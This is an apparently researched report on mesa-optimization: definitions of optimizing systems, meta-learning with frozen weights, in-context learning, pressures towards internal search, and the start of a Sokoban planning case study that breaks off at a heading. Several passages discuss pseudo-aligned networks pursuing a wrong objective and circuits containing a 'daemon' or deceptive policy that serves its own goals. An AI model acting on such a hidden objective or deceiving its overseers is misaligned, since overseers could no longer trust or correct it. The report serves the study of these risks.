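Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system without reference to its mechanism. It is a physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom even after a push. Flint's definition excludes a satellite, because a push leaves it in a different orbit. It also excludes a capped bottle of water, because the bottle has no fewer target states than starting states, and a drop outside it has no tendency to go back in.

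Flint's computational example is a program that finds √2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone changes its estimate from 1.2 to 1.7 partway through, the program still reaches √2. Flint says that any number would work in place of 1.7, but the basin of attraction of √2 doesn't include every number. Changing the estimate to −1 leads to −√2, and with the step size in Flint's code, changing it to 100 makes the estimates grow without limit.

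Such systems differ in three properties. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot moving a vase divides easily into robot and vase, while a growing tree has no such clear division. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells can make it move the vase somewhere else, but no tiny change will make a ball in a valley roll to a different part of it.

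Flint's definition includes many things that never search, such as the tree, and it can exclude a search whose false world model keeps it from steering anything outside the computer. A reader of Demski's essay objects that some optimization isn't iterative. To minimize (x − 3)², a program can set the derivative, 2(x − 3), to zero and solve for x = 3, without improving on a first guess or comparing candidates. By the definition of internal search used here, a network that had learned this algebra would optimize without searching.

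### Is search a fallback?

Demski wrote that a search becomes pure control when scoring options takes too many resources. A reader replied that this is backwards, because people resort to search when they can't do control theory. If a hot tub is at 60°F and should be at 102°F, the best policy is to leave the heater on while the water is too cold, and nobody needs to compare patterns of switching it on and off to work that out. The same principle holds with noisy sensors, since engineers can calculate the best estimate of the temperature and act on that. The reader compared search to finding an area by adding up many thin strips, and control theory to solving the integral exactly.

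Demski accepted most of this but thought it tied search too closely to ignorance. Search works best when the situation is well understood, as in chess, where the rules are known exactly and nothing is random or hidden. Someone who knows little about a situation can't design an optimal controller, but can't set up a good search either. He also argued that each method can help the other: a controller can use search when no direct rule is available, and a search can use control when testing options takes a lot of time or resources.

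Controlling a hot tub and playing chess differ more in whether people's knowledge yields an easily computed rule than in how much people know. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but no one has a short formula for finding it. Search makes up for the lack of a formula, and training may also do so by storing a good approximation.

### Four combinations

One reader discussing *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* treats amortized systems as controllers and direct ones as optimizers in Hubinger's sense. To make the two distinctions easier to separate, the table below uses columns for the problem and rows for when the optimizing happens.

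| | Selection: options can be compared before one counts | Control: every action counts when taken |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A program generates 100 answers to a question and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest | A robot's program plans several steps ahead, takes the first step, then plans again |
| Amortized | A language model trained on such winning answers gives a high-scoring answer at the first attempt | A learned policy turns each sensor reading directly into motor commands |

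The left-hand column reuses the earlier reward-model example, in which the amortized language model compares nothing when it runs. The robot in the upper right uses model predictive control. Millidge explains in the same discussion that small errors in a long plan grow quickly, so practical systems replan at every step. Each round of planning is a selection process, but the robot can't undo a step it has taken. The learned policy faces the same control problem and may make the same movements without comparing any plans.

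*Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes behaviour shaped by past selection from behaviour guided by predictions, which is closer to the distinction between the rows. It calls the first kind "selective" and gives tree search in Connect Four as an example of the second, although that search is selection in Demski's terms.

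## Learned optimizers, learned controllers and learned learners

Gradient descent is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition because it searches through possible weights for ones that give a low loss. For the network it produces to be an optimizer too, the network must search as it runs through candidates such as moves, plans or policies, and it must explicitly represent the objective used to rank them.

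The breadth-first search from the first section qualifies because it tests whether each candidate route reaches the goal. Changing the goal cell in that test would make the program find routes to a different cell. The table of stored answers doesn't search, because it looks up one route without evaluating it.

It is not always clear whether a system has an "explicit" objective. The breadth-first program finds short routes because it lists them in order of length, and no part of it stores a score for shortness. Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is no general and precise definition of an optimizer. Whether a system searches also depends on what is counted as part of it. When a program samples 100 answers from a language model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, the combined system searches, but the language model may not.

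Programmers can deliberately build search into a network, as in TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning network that runs a tree search over its own representation of its environment. Hubinger and colleagues were interested in networks that learn something similar without anyone intending it. They called these networks "mesa-optimizers" because "mesa" has been proposed as the opposite of "meta", and the optimizer is one level below the training process instead of one level above. The term refers to the whole network, not to a separate agent inside it.

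### Three objectives in the red-door maze

The maze with red doors involves three objectives that are easy to confuse.

| Objective | What it is | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Base objective | The criterion by which training selects the network | 1 for reaching a door, 0 otherwise |
| Mesa-objective | The criterion that the network's own search uses, if it has one | Perhaps 1 for reaching something red, 0 otherwise |
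| Behavioural objective | The objective that the network's behaviour appears to optimize | "Reach red things", if it goes to them even when the doors are blue |

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer robustly aligned if its objective still matches the base objective in new situations, and pseudo-aligned if the two match only on the training data. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between these two objectives, while outer alignment concerns the gap between the base objective and what the programmers wanted. For example, if they wanted the network to leave the building but rewarded it for reaching any door, including cupboard doors, a network that faithfully pursued the reward might go to a cupboard door instead of leaving.

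Formally, a system's behavioural objective is the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from its behaviour. Any behaviour can be explained by some reward, so a behavioural objective can be uninformative. For example, a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective "1 for doing what this bottle cap does, 0 for anything else". A network that goes to red things has a more informative behavioural objective, but it could produce that behaviour with or without an internal search. If it only steers towards red patches in view, without searching, it has no mesa-objective.

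Hubinger and colleagues therefore define optimization by a network's internal structure. Once training ends, the base objective no longer affects what the network does. A network that searches for routes to red things can find a good route in an unfamiliar maze, so its skill may carry over even though its aim is wrong. The researchers cautiously compare this to evolution, which selected human brains for reproductive success but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. However, a structural definition can't be applied just by observing a network's behavior.

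### Demski's three kinds

Demski thought the definition was too narrow. He called networks that meet it mesa-searchers, and distinguished them from mesa-controllers, which steer without searching, and mesa-learners, which run a learning process in their activations while their weights stay fixed.

All three could appear in variants of the red-door maze. A mesa-searcher compares routes and takes one that ends at something red. A mesa-controller turns towards whatever red thing is in view and keeps correcting its course. If the rewarded colour changes from maze to maze and the network receives its latest reward as an input, a mesa-learner might try a red door, get nothing, try a blue one, get a reward, and then go to blue doors for the rest of that maze.

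Demski saw some sense in the narrow definition, because a mesa-searcher might model the world, including the training process, and use that model to make sophisticated plans. Mesa-searchers also seemed easier to deal with in theory, since training that strongly favoured fast programs might replace a search with a table of the answers it would have found. But he pointed out that researchers could solve the problem for mesa-searchers and still face it in practice with mesa-controllers.

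Mesa-learners made Demski less confident that a thermostat-like controller poses little threat, because a learning process can adapt to new situations and produce behaviour that nobody saw in training. His concern came from experiments that were already several years old.

### Learning with frozen weights

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought the closest existing work to mesa-optimizers was on meta-reinforcement learning, though researchers have since described a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban as a mesa-optimizer. Meta-reinforcement learning trains a network on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to another one. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained small recurrent networks on slot-machine problems, the multi-armed bandits of the previous section. Each episode gave the network 100 pulls on two machines with new,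 hidden odds. At every step the network received its previous action and the resulting reward, and its activations carried over to the next step.

After 20,000 training episodes, the researchers set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new problems. The network still moved from trying both machines to favouring the better one. The best training runs lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal under certain conditions. Networks that did not receive the reward as an input performed at chance level.

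Another of their tests involved giving up reward to get information. One of ten machines paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. An eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which machine paid 5. The network had five pulls. Trying the ten machines one by one until finding the good one, then staying with it, earns 11 on average. The trained network instead pulled the eleventh machine first and then the good one four times, which earns 20.55 on average.

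Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, independently trained networks in much the same way. The name refers to a slow reinforcement-learning algorithm that sets the weights and a fast one that the network runs in its activations. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two remain separable in theory, though there is only one network. With 50 slot machines and 10 pulls, the RL² network earned 6.8 on average, against 6.6 for the best hand-designed method. With 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, less than the 463.7 earned by the Gittins index but more than the 249.6 earned by random pulls.

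Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins method, and it matched that method's scores. The network evidently had enough capacity, so the slow algorithm was the bottleneck. The result also shows that a network can learn to behave like a good learning algorithm by imitating it. The network learns a map from past pulls and rewards to the next pull, which is amortized optimization as defined in the second section.

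The fast learning can differ a lot from the training that produced it. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed that the brain works similarly, with the dopamine system slowly training the prefrontal cortex to learn quickly. In one of their simulations, the payout odds were stable in some periods and volatile in others. With its weights frozen, the network adjusted faster in volatile periods, as people do. Its effective learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train its weights.

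### What the two-step task can show

None of this shows whether the networks plan. Neuroscientists have a standard test for planning, the two-step task. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed it to separate model-based from model-free influences on people's choices, and they found both (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*).

In the 2016 version by Wang and colleagues, each trial begins with a choice between two actions. Action 1 leads to state A 75% of the time and otherwise to state B, while action 2 has the opposite odds. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better state changes from episode to episode. If A is the better state, action 1 is rewarded with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 and action 2 with probability 0.30.

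Trials with an unusual transition distinguish simple model-free learning from planning. Suppose an agent takes action 2, which rarely leads to A, but lands in A and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat action 2. A planner that knows the transition probabilities raises its estimate of A's value and switches to action 1, which usually leads there. The trained network switched, although its training algorithm was model-free.

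*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) had already shown that strategies without planning can produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone does not establish that the network had learned to plan. One such strategy uses the last trial as a cue for a stored response, such as "after a reward in A, take action 1". Another keeps a running estimate of which state is currently good and follows a fixed rule for which action to take in each case. Neither predicts the consequences of its actions when it chooses. Both earn more reward than the simple model-free learner, so training would tend to favour them. Wang and colleagues suspected that their network used a strategy of this kind.

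Wang and colleagues (2018) made a stronger case for model-based behaviour. The network's choices depended on several earlier trials, as a planner's would, which they said ruled out an alternative, model-free mechanism. The network's reward prediction errors also closely tracked those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89) and had almost no relation to those of a model-free one. Dependence on several trials is evidence against a rule that uses only the last trial, but it is weaker evidence against a running estimate of the good state, which also builds up over many trials.

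*What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* (Li and Mattar, 2022) compared these explanations. Li and Mattar trained recurrent networks on the task, examined their activations and fitted several kinds of model to their choices. The planning and running-estimate models both fitted well overall, but only the running-estimate model predicted the choice probabilities from trial to trial. Further training brought the networks closer to that model. For this task, the best evidence favours a compact memory and a stored rule over look-ahead.

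A harder version of the task occasionally reverses the transition odds, so that action 1 starts leading mostly to B. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses this design to block fixed rules that map the location of recent rewards to an action. The design might not block every alternative to planning in a trained network. With two possible good states and two sets of odds, there are only four situations to tell apart, and a network trained on enough reversals could store the right action for each.

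### Shah's objection

Some alignment researchers took the frozen-weight results as evidence that mesa-optimization was likely and hard to avoid. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the results followed from basic reinforcement-learning theory. If the odds are hidden and change in every episode, the best policy has to depend on past rewards. Researchers who train a network well on such problems should therefore expect a policy that explores first and then exploits.

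In the two-machine problem, a network could improve throughout the episode without searching through possible actions or plans. If all odds are equally likely at the start, the only useful information in the history is four counts, the wins and losses on each machine. The estimated chance of a win on a machine is (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2), so three wins in four pulls give an estimate of 0.67, and one win in two pulls gives 0.5. The network could keep the counts in its activations and apply a stored rule to them and to the number of pulls left.

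Shah accepted the label "learned learning algorithm" for this, but argued that it provided almost no evidence of search in the weights, because the cited experiments measured behaviour. Hubinger agreed that they showed little about internal structure. He added that we should expect learning inside the network, since the training algorithm can respond to an action only after the network has taken it. If acting well requires learning something first, the network has to do that learning itself.

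One reply was that the researchers had shown more than improvement, because they used the two-step task to look for planning. Li and Mattar's later analysis weakens that reply. Another reply was to ask how a network could quickly and reliably find a target in Duan and colleagues' mazes without something that deserved to be called search. The answer depends on what "search" means. A network can explore a maze by moving through it and remembering where it has been, without comparing any routes internally. This is a search of the territory in Wentworth's sense.

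A third reply was based on the networks' activations, which seem to track the quantities an ideal statistical reasoner would need. On this view, the networks have learned amortized Bayesian inference, which is more sophisticated than a rule like "repeat whatever won last time" but no closer to internal search.

### Finding a known task or learning a new one

Shah's objection raises the question of whether these networks learn or only work out which familiar task they are facing. Demski illustrates the problem with weather forecasts. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a forecaster that predicts a second rainy day has only learned a fact about the weather. If instead longer rainy spells are more likely to continue, the forecaster becomes more confident of rain with every wet day, which looks like learning from examples. If the patterns keep changing, a good forecaster has to adapt to so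 many situations that it begins to resemble a general learning algorithm.

For example, suppose there are two equally likely climates. In one, the weather stays the same each day with probability 0.9, and in the other it changes with probability 0.9. The forecaster initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to a change. This rises to 0.82 after one change and 0.89 after two in a row. Its forecasts improve quickly while its weights stay fixed, but it has only identified which of two climates already encoded in its weights it is observing.

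If the weather repeats a new pattern, such as rain, rain, sun, this forecaster soon settles on the changeable climate and predicts a change every day, so it is wrong one day in three indefinitely. A forecaster with a general ability to find patterns would stop making mistakes. Demski reserves "mesa-learner" for networks with that ability, and calls what this forecaster does "task location". The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that when the language model GPT-3 sees a few worked sums, it is more likely to recognize that the task is arithmetic than to learn arithmetic from them. Demski was not sure which description fitted GPT-3, and said he had no idea which fitted the reinforcement-learning networks.

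Wang and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of machines whose chances of paying out always added up to 1, so a loss on one suggested that the other was more likely to pay out. These networks did very well on such pairs but worse than other networks when the chances were independent, as one would expect if they had learned to assume this link and couldn't unlearn it. However, some networks trained on only two settings of the chances did well across the whole range.

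In a different experiment, the network chose repeatedly between two pictures, only one of which earned a reward. Once trained, it needed only one trial to identify the rewarded picture, even with pictures it had never seen. This falls somewhere between location and learning, because the pictures were new but the task had the same structure as in training. Only 43% of training runs reached the top level of performance, even with the better of two designs.

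### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Language models also adapt with frozen weights when they pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. An ordinary transformer has no recurrent memory, but it can use all the preceding text each time it produces a token. A recurrent memory is computed from the same text, so a large and deep enough transformer can reconstruct what that memory would hold.

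In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues made a specific claim about how this might work, which is that transformers can learn in context by gradient descent. Their basic case is a prompt with pairs of numbers or vectors (xᵢ, yᵢ), followed by a new x whose y the network has to predict. Suppose a program fits a linear rule y = w · x by gradient descent, starting from w = 0, with half the sum of squared errors as its loss. After one step of size α, its prediction for the new x is

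α · Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, can compute the same sum. It compares the new x with each earlier xᵢ, uses the result to weight yᵢ, and adds up the weighted values. The match is exact for a simplified layer that skips the usual step of normalizing the weights.

With α = 0.1 and the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit y = 2x, one step of gradient descent gives w = 1 and a prediction of 3 for x = 3. A second step gives w = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5, and further steps approach the correct answer, 6. Several layers can carry out several steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that single simplified layers trained on such problems closely matched one step of gradient descent, while deeper networks learned an improved version that converged faster.

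Whether this makes the network a mesa-optimizer depends on how one reads the definition. Several steps that each reduce the error on the examples look like a search through possible rules, with that error as the objective. A single layer, however, only computes a weighted sum and never evaluates a second candidate rule. In either case the objective is to fit the examples in the prompt, which is very different from a goal like reaching red things.

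The claim is also much better supported for small networks trained on regression than for language models. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi pointed out that a gradient step on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, whereas language models are sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt. They also found that in-context learning and actual gradient descent changed a language model's outputs in different ways.

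In 2025 Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google took a more general approach. They showed that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is equivalent to a small change in the block's weights. The core of the argument is short. If the prompt changes the input to a weight matrix W from a to a + d, the output is W(a + d), and a matrix W + ΔW would give the same output from the original a if

ΔW = (W d) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

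This works for any change d, helpful or not. The equivalence therefore shows that a prompt can have the same effect as a weight update, but showing that the update reduces an error, as a step of gradient descent would, requires further evidence.

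## What pushes training towards search or away from it

Networks can adapt quickly without searching, so training will produce internal search only if something about the task or the training method favours it. To find what that might be, Hubinger and colleagues contrasted tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly with a few simple rules, with chess and Go, where the best programs of the time relied on tree search. Chess and Go have so many possible positions that a network can't learn a separate answer for each one during training.

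### A budget of optimization

Their toy model makes this idea precise. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, and each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. There are N kinds of situation, and each needs its own policy. Training can spend bits on tuning the network's responses directly, or on building a search procedure that contributes x bits every time the network runs. Building the search procedure costs f(x) bits. The rest of the budget is divided among the N kinds, so each kind receives a total of

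(P − f(x)) / N + x

In this model, training reaches the x that maximizes this total. One more bit of search adds one bit in every situation but uses up f′(x) bits of tuning, a loss of f′(x)/N bits per situation. The gain and loss are equal at the best x, so f′(x) = N.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. If f(x) = 1,000x² and P = 1,000,000, then f′(x) = 2,000x, and the best x is N/2,000. Because f(x) can't exceed P, x stops growing at √1,000, or about 31.6 bits, when N is about 63,000.

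| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits from search (x) | Cost of building the search | Bits from tuning, per kind | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 60,000 | 30 | 900,000 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |
| 200,000 | 31.6 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 31.6 | 5 |

Search adds almost nothing with 2,000 kinds of situation, but it contributes more than tuning once there are about 36,500. The size of the budget affects only the upper limit on x. Below that limit, any extra training goes entirely into tuning.

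The result assumes that the amount of optimization needed to build a search procedure doesn't depend on N, which Hubinger and colleagues justify by saying that a search algorithm looks much the same in any environment. It also assumes that the bits from tuning and search add up. In AlphaZero they don't, because a better-tuned policy also makes each round of search more productive. N is vague, since people can divide an environment into kinds more or less finely. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it may not reach the best x.

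### When situations share structure

The most important assumption is that each kind of situation needs a completely separate policy. If each bit of tuning helps in m kinds of situation instead of one, the tuning term becomes m(P − f(x))/N, and the best x falls to N/(2,000m). With m = 10, the optimum for an environment with 20,000 kinds of situation is one bit of search, the same as for 2,000 unrelated kinds. Dead-end filling is an extreme case of this sharing, because one rule works in every maze without loops.

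In experiments on in-context learning, whether a model generalized depended on both the number of training tasks and their spread, so the number alone is not enough to measure diversity. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks and varied the range of angles from which the tasks came, from 15° to 180°. Models trained on a narrow range did poorly on tasks far outside it.

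Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compared stored and general solutions more directly. In one of their three settings, a transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. It can memorize the training urns and identify the current one, or it can estimate the mix of balls from the draws so far, which also works for new urns. Networks trained on few urns behaved as if they had memorized them, and networks trained on many used the general method. Networks trained on an intermediate number generalized at first, then drifted towards memorizing with more training. That fits the toy model's prediction that extra training goes into tuning. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar effect of diversity. With 10 training tasks, the loss on new tasks rose during training, but with 100 it fell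 steadily.

These results support the claim that diversity makes networks less likely to store answers. They give much less support to the claim that diversity leads to search, because the general method for the urn task just counts balls, without searching. A diverse task can favour a good formula over both a table of stored answers and a search.

### Short programs and fast programs

Training also tends to favour simple functions, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that search is a compact way to encode a complicated policy. Their example is a single long maze, where recording each move takes 2 bits and a route of 5,000 moves takes 10,000 bits. If a maze-searching program takes 4,000 bits, it encodes the same behaviour in less space and would also solve mazes that weren't in training. The saving is greatest when situations differ in detail but share an overall structure, as chess positions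 do, and there would be no saving for a network trained to classify random noise.

The argument depends on how training measures simplicity. The usual theoretical measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, however long that program takes to run. By this measure, sorting a list by shuffling it at random until it happens to be in order counts as simple, because the program is short. But in gradient descent, programmers fix the number and size of the layers in advance, and training looks for weights that give the best results within that amount of computation. If a network uses layers to compare routes, it can't use them for better rules of thumb, and it gets no direct reward for having a shorter program.

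Ivan Vendrov thinks that networks generalize because training keeps the sum of their squared weights low, which is different from having a short description. He argues on these grounds that gradient descent doesn't select for inner search. Another commenter replied that low squared weights and short descriptions may be related, since solutions with low squared weights seem to use fewer independent features. Vendrov agreed that a rough equivalence would matter a lot to his view.

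Wurgaft and colleagues provide some evidence that description length matters. They predicted which method a network would use from

log-odds of memorizing = γ · t^(1−α) · ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here t is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing method's loss is than the general method's. K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorizing and general methods, which they estimated by compressing the code and data for each. After they fitted the three constants α, β and γ, the formula predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, and it did worse when they removed its assumptions. But β fell as they made the networks' layers wider, so larger networks had a smaller penalty for complexity and memorized more. This means larger networks have less need for a search procedure, even though they have more room for one.

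A penalty on running time favours answers stored in advance over search, so Hubinger and colleagues expect it to disfavour mesa-optimizers, while they expect a penalty on description length to favour them. A fixed number of layers isn't exactly a time penalty, since training doesn't reward a network for leaving layers unused, but it has a similar effect on any search that needs more steps than the layers allow.

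### Wentworth's reply about general problem solving

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), a response to Vendrov, John Wentworth argues that people who call search inefficient usually have in mind a process that generates whole plans and discards the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store instead looks for a free slot in their calendar, chooses a shop near wherever they will be, and leaves the exact route for later. Most of their thinking is about constraints, each of which rules out many plans at once.

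One general way to make search efficient is to ignore some of the constraints and use the solution to the easier problem as a guide. In a maze, the easier problem has no walls. The A* search algorithm always extends the route with the lowest sum of moves made so far and moves still needed if there were no walls. On the new grid in the first section, that sum is 6 for every cell on the best route after the first move. It is 8 or more for every cell in the top and bottom rows, so A* finds the route without exploring either row.

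Wentworth adds that such guides usually depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Ignoring walls in a maze helps with any start and finish, and checking the calendar first helps someone short of time with almost any errand. Search is also recursive. A driver going from Los Angeles to Seattle can use the same procedure to find a route to Sacramento first. A network that could reuse one procedure would need fewer parts than one with a separate procedure for every goal. Wentworth therefore expects training in varied environments to favour a general search that accepts many goals.

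Vendrov accepted much of this. He came to see general ways of producing guides as a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks, despite the computation it requires. But he thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, and he still rejected the argument from compression for current training methods. He had already allowed that search might work better than rules of thumb in domains with few regularities, such as randomized mazes.

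Part of the dispute is about what "search" means. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as anything that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. One commenter pointed out that this seems to include solving a least-squares problem by inverting a matrix, which gives the answer without comparing candidates. Wentworth's argument is therefore partly an argument for general problem solving, which a network could achieve without internal search as this report defines it.

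### Memory, reachability and built-in search

Memory makes search easier to run. A network that can save intermediate results doesn't have to complete a search before producing its next output, so a time limit on each step matters less. Recurrent networks have this advantage, and looping a block of layers adds both memory and depth.

Gradient descent may not find a search procedure even if the procedure would work well. Hubinger and colleagues call an algorithm reachable if a path of roughly steady improvement leads to it. Search may not be reachable, because a part that generates candidates is of little use without a part that evaluates them. To include this in the toy model, suppose that search contributes nothing until training has used 100,000 bits on its basic parts. Search is then not worth building for fewer than 20,000 kinds of situation. At 20,000, the best x jumps from 0 to 10 bits,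 but gradient descent might stay at 0 because the first steps towards search bring no improvement.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies a simpler mechanism with the same problem. Its transformers read sequences in which the chance of each next symbol depends on the current one. To predict a sequence with unfamiliar probabilities, the network has to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and see what followed them. One layer labels each position with the symbol before it, and another looks for labels that match the current symbol. If β and δ are the strengths of these two parts, the obvious benefit near the start of training is proportional to β × δ, so when both are zero, strengthening only one doesn't help.

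Gibson and colleagues found that training gets past this point because weak correlations in the sequences make each part slightly useful on its own. Both parts grow slowly while the loss hardly changes, and then the loss drops sharply. This shows that a long period without visible progress doesn't necessarily mean that training can't find an algorithm. It doesn't show that training can easily find a tree search, which has more parts that depend on each other. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe a trained network as a model organism for mesa-optimizers, which suggests that gradient descent can produce planning in at least one case.

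The order in which mechanisms become useful also matters. Gibson and colleagues' networks memorized the training odds when there were fewer than about 94 sets of odds, and learned the general method when there were more. Slowing the learning of the general method roughly doubled that threshold, and telling the network which set it was seeing raised it tenfold. Whichever mechanism predicted better early on received more of the later training. Up to an estimated 7,000 sets, networks that had learned the general method would still switch to memorizing if they trained long enough. Gibson and colleagues attribute this upper threshold to the network's limited capacity for storing and retrieving the odds.

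Programmers can also reduce the need for internal search by running a search outside the network, as in AlphaZero. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this might weaken the pressure towards mesa-optimization, though a network that looked a few moves ahead by itself could still give better evaluations.

Another option is to train several narrow systems instead of one general one. In the toy model, ten networks could each handle 2,000 of the 20,000 kinds of situation with a tenth of the budget. Each would do best with 1 bit of search, for a total of 50.5 bits per situation, compared with 55 for the single network. The loss is small here, but the model leaves out anything a general system might gain from structure common to all the situations.

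### The smallest circuit

If time penalties discourage search, an extreme penalty might rule it out. In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano raised a version of this idea by asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates without loops) that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", an agent that solves the problem only because doing so serves its own goals. Intuitively, it couldn't, because the agent has to work out whether to solve the problem, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just solve it. This is hard to prove because the agent's reasoning could be so entangled with the useful computation that no efficient procedure could separate them.

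Hubinger and colleagues made a stronger conjecture, which they called speculative, that no minimal-size or minimal-depth circuit for solving a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. Size and depth are quite different requirements, since a table of answers can be shallow but very large. A program that runs for t steps can be turned into a circuit with roughly t² gates, so a search that finishes quickly gives a far smaller circuit than a table of answers for billions of mazes. Minimal size therefore penalizes tables as well as slow searches. The search circuit and the table are about the same size only when the search takes exponentially long in the size of the input.

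Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) presents a counterexample to Christiano's idea. It assumes that for some set of tasks, such as classifying images from supplied examples, the smallest circuit learns a policy from the examples and then runs it. It also assumes that the learned policy behaves deceptively on at least one of those tasks. Hubinger combines all the tasks into one. The smallest circuit for the combined task has to use the same learning procedure, so it also produces a deceptive policy on some input. The policies a minimal circuit learns need not be minimal themselves, because the fastest way to find a policy may find one that is slower than necessary.

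One reader noted that the proof doesn't use any property specific to deception or search. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then some single task has a smallest circuit that misbehaves. The argument therefore depends heavily on its assumptions.

Rohin Shah doubted the assumption about learning. He argued that people use machine learning because they can't write the finished program directly, but nobody has to discover the smallest circuit, so it could contain the finished policies. Hubinger replied that a table grows with the number of tasks while a learning algorithm doesn't. He said he would be surprised if anything could find the minimum of any convex function (a bowl-shaped curve or surface) much faster than a method like gradient descent. Shah agreed that a table would fail with unlimited inputs, but still expected a set of very good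 heuristics to beat learning. Neither proved his claim about which circuit is smallest.

Vanessa Kosoy's counterexample uses a circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a series of games. The opponent knows that the later games will be different, so in the training games it plays like an agent that searches for a strategy whose best reply is as easy as possible to exploit. The smallest circuit that predicts those moves contains that agent. A player who relies on the circuit wins in training but loses later. Demski at first thought the circuit imitated a searcher without searching. Kosoy answered that simulating a searching agent is itself a search, and that the conversion to t² gates makes the circuit much closer to running the search than to storing its results.

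In Kosoy's example, the agent comes from the data, because the circuit is supposed to predict something that plans. The same could happen without an adversary, since much of language models' training data records the behaviour of people with goals.

### Predicting people who plan

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that modelling people could lead a network to develop its own optimization. Their argument can be set out as four premises.

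1. Much of the training data comes from people pursuing goals.
2. To predict those people well in new situations, a network has to work out what would serve their goals.
3. The best way for the network to do this is to run a planning process similar to theirs.
4. A network with that machinery can also use it to choose its own outputs.

The first premise clearly holds for language models. The second holds only partly, because a predictor can achieve a low average loss by handling common situations well and guessing in the rare ones where a person's plan would be surprising.

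The main reply, which concerns the third premise, is that a predictor can store the demonstrators' conclusions without repeating the reasoning behind them, as AlphaZero's network can with the results of its tree search. Storing conclusions works well when people often face similar problems or when a few rules account for most of what they do, but badly when each problem is new and its answer depends on many details. The toy model's trade-off between tuning and search therefore applies to imitation too.

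Limited depth also counts against the third premise, unless the model can use a chain of thought. A person may think for an hour before writing down one number, and a single forward pass may have too few sequential steps to reproduce that thinking, even if doing so would lower the loss.

The last premise leaves a further gap. A network that predicts many different people needs planning machinery that can take each person's goal as an input. This machinery resembles Wentworth's general search, but it doesn't give the network a fixed mesa-objective. Something else in training would have to make the network use it consistently for one goal.

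When a network is trained on human data, it is hard to tell whether it has stored conclusions or learned to plan, because nobody knows exactly how the people reached their decisions. Networks trained to imitate a chess engine allow a cleaner test, since the engine's moves come from a known search.

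## A Sokoban network that learned to plan

A network trained on records of human behavior may plan because the people in those records did. One network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban was instead trained only with rewards, without examples of good play or a world model, so any planning it does must have come from that training. Researchers have since worked out much of how its weights produce its moves.

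### Why wrong pushes are permanent

A Sokoban player pushes boxes onto target squares in a grid with walls. Walking into a box moves it one square ahead if that square is free, but the player can't pull boxes. In the small level below, P is the player, B a box, T the target and # a wall.

```
  # # # # # #
  # . . . . #
  # . B . T #
  # P . . . #
  # # # # # #
```

The moves up, right, right solve this level. If the player goes right and then up instead, the box is pushed against the top wall. The player would have to stand inside the wall to push it back down, so the level can no longer be solved.

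Researchers use levels with four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight area, where a push that helps one box can block another. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a limited amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method that works on levels of every size.

### The DRC network

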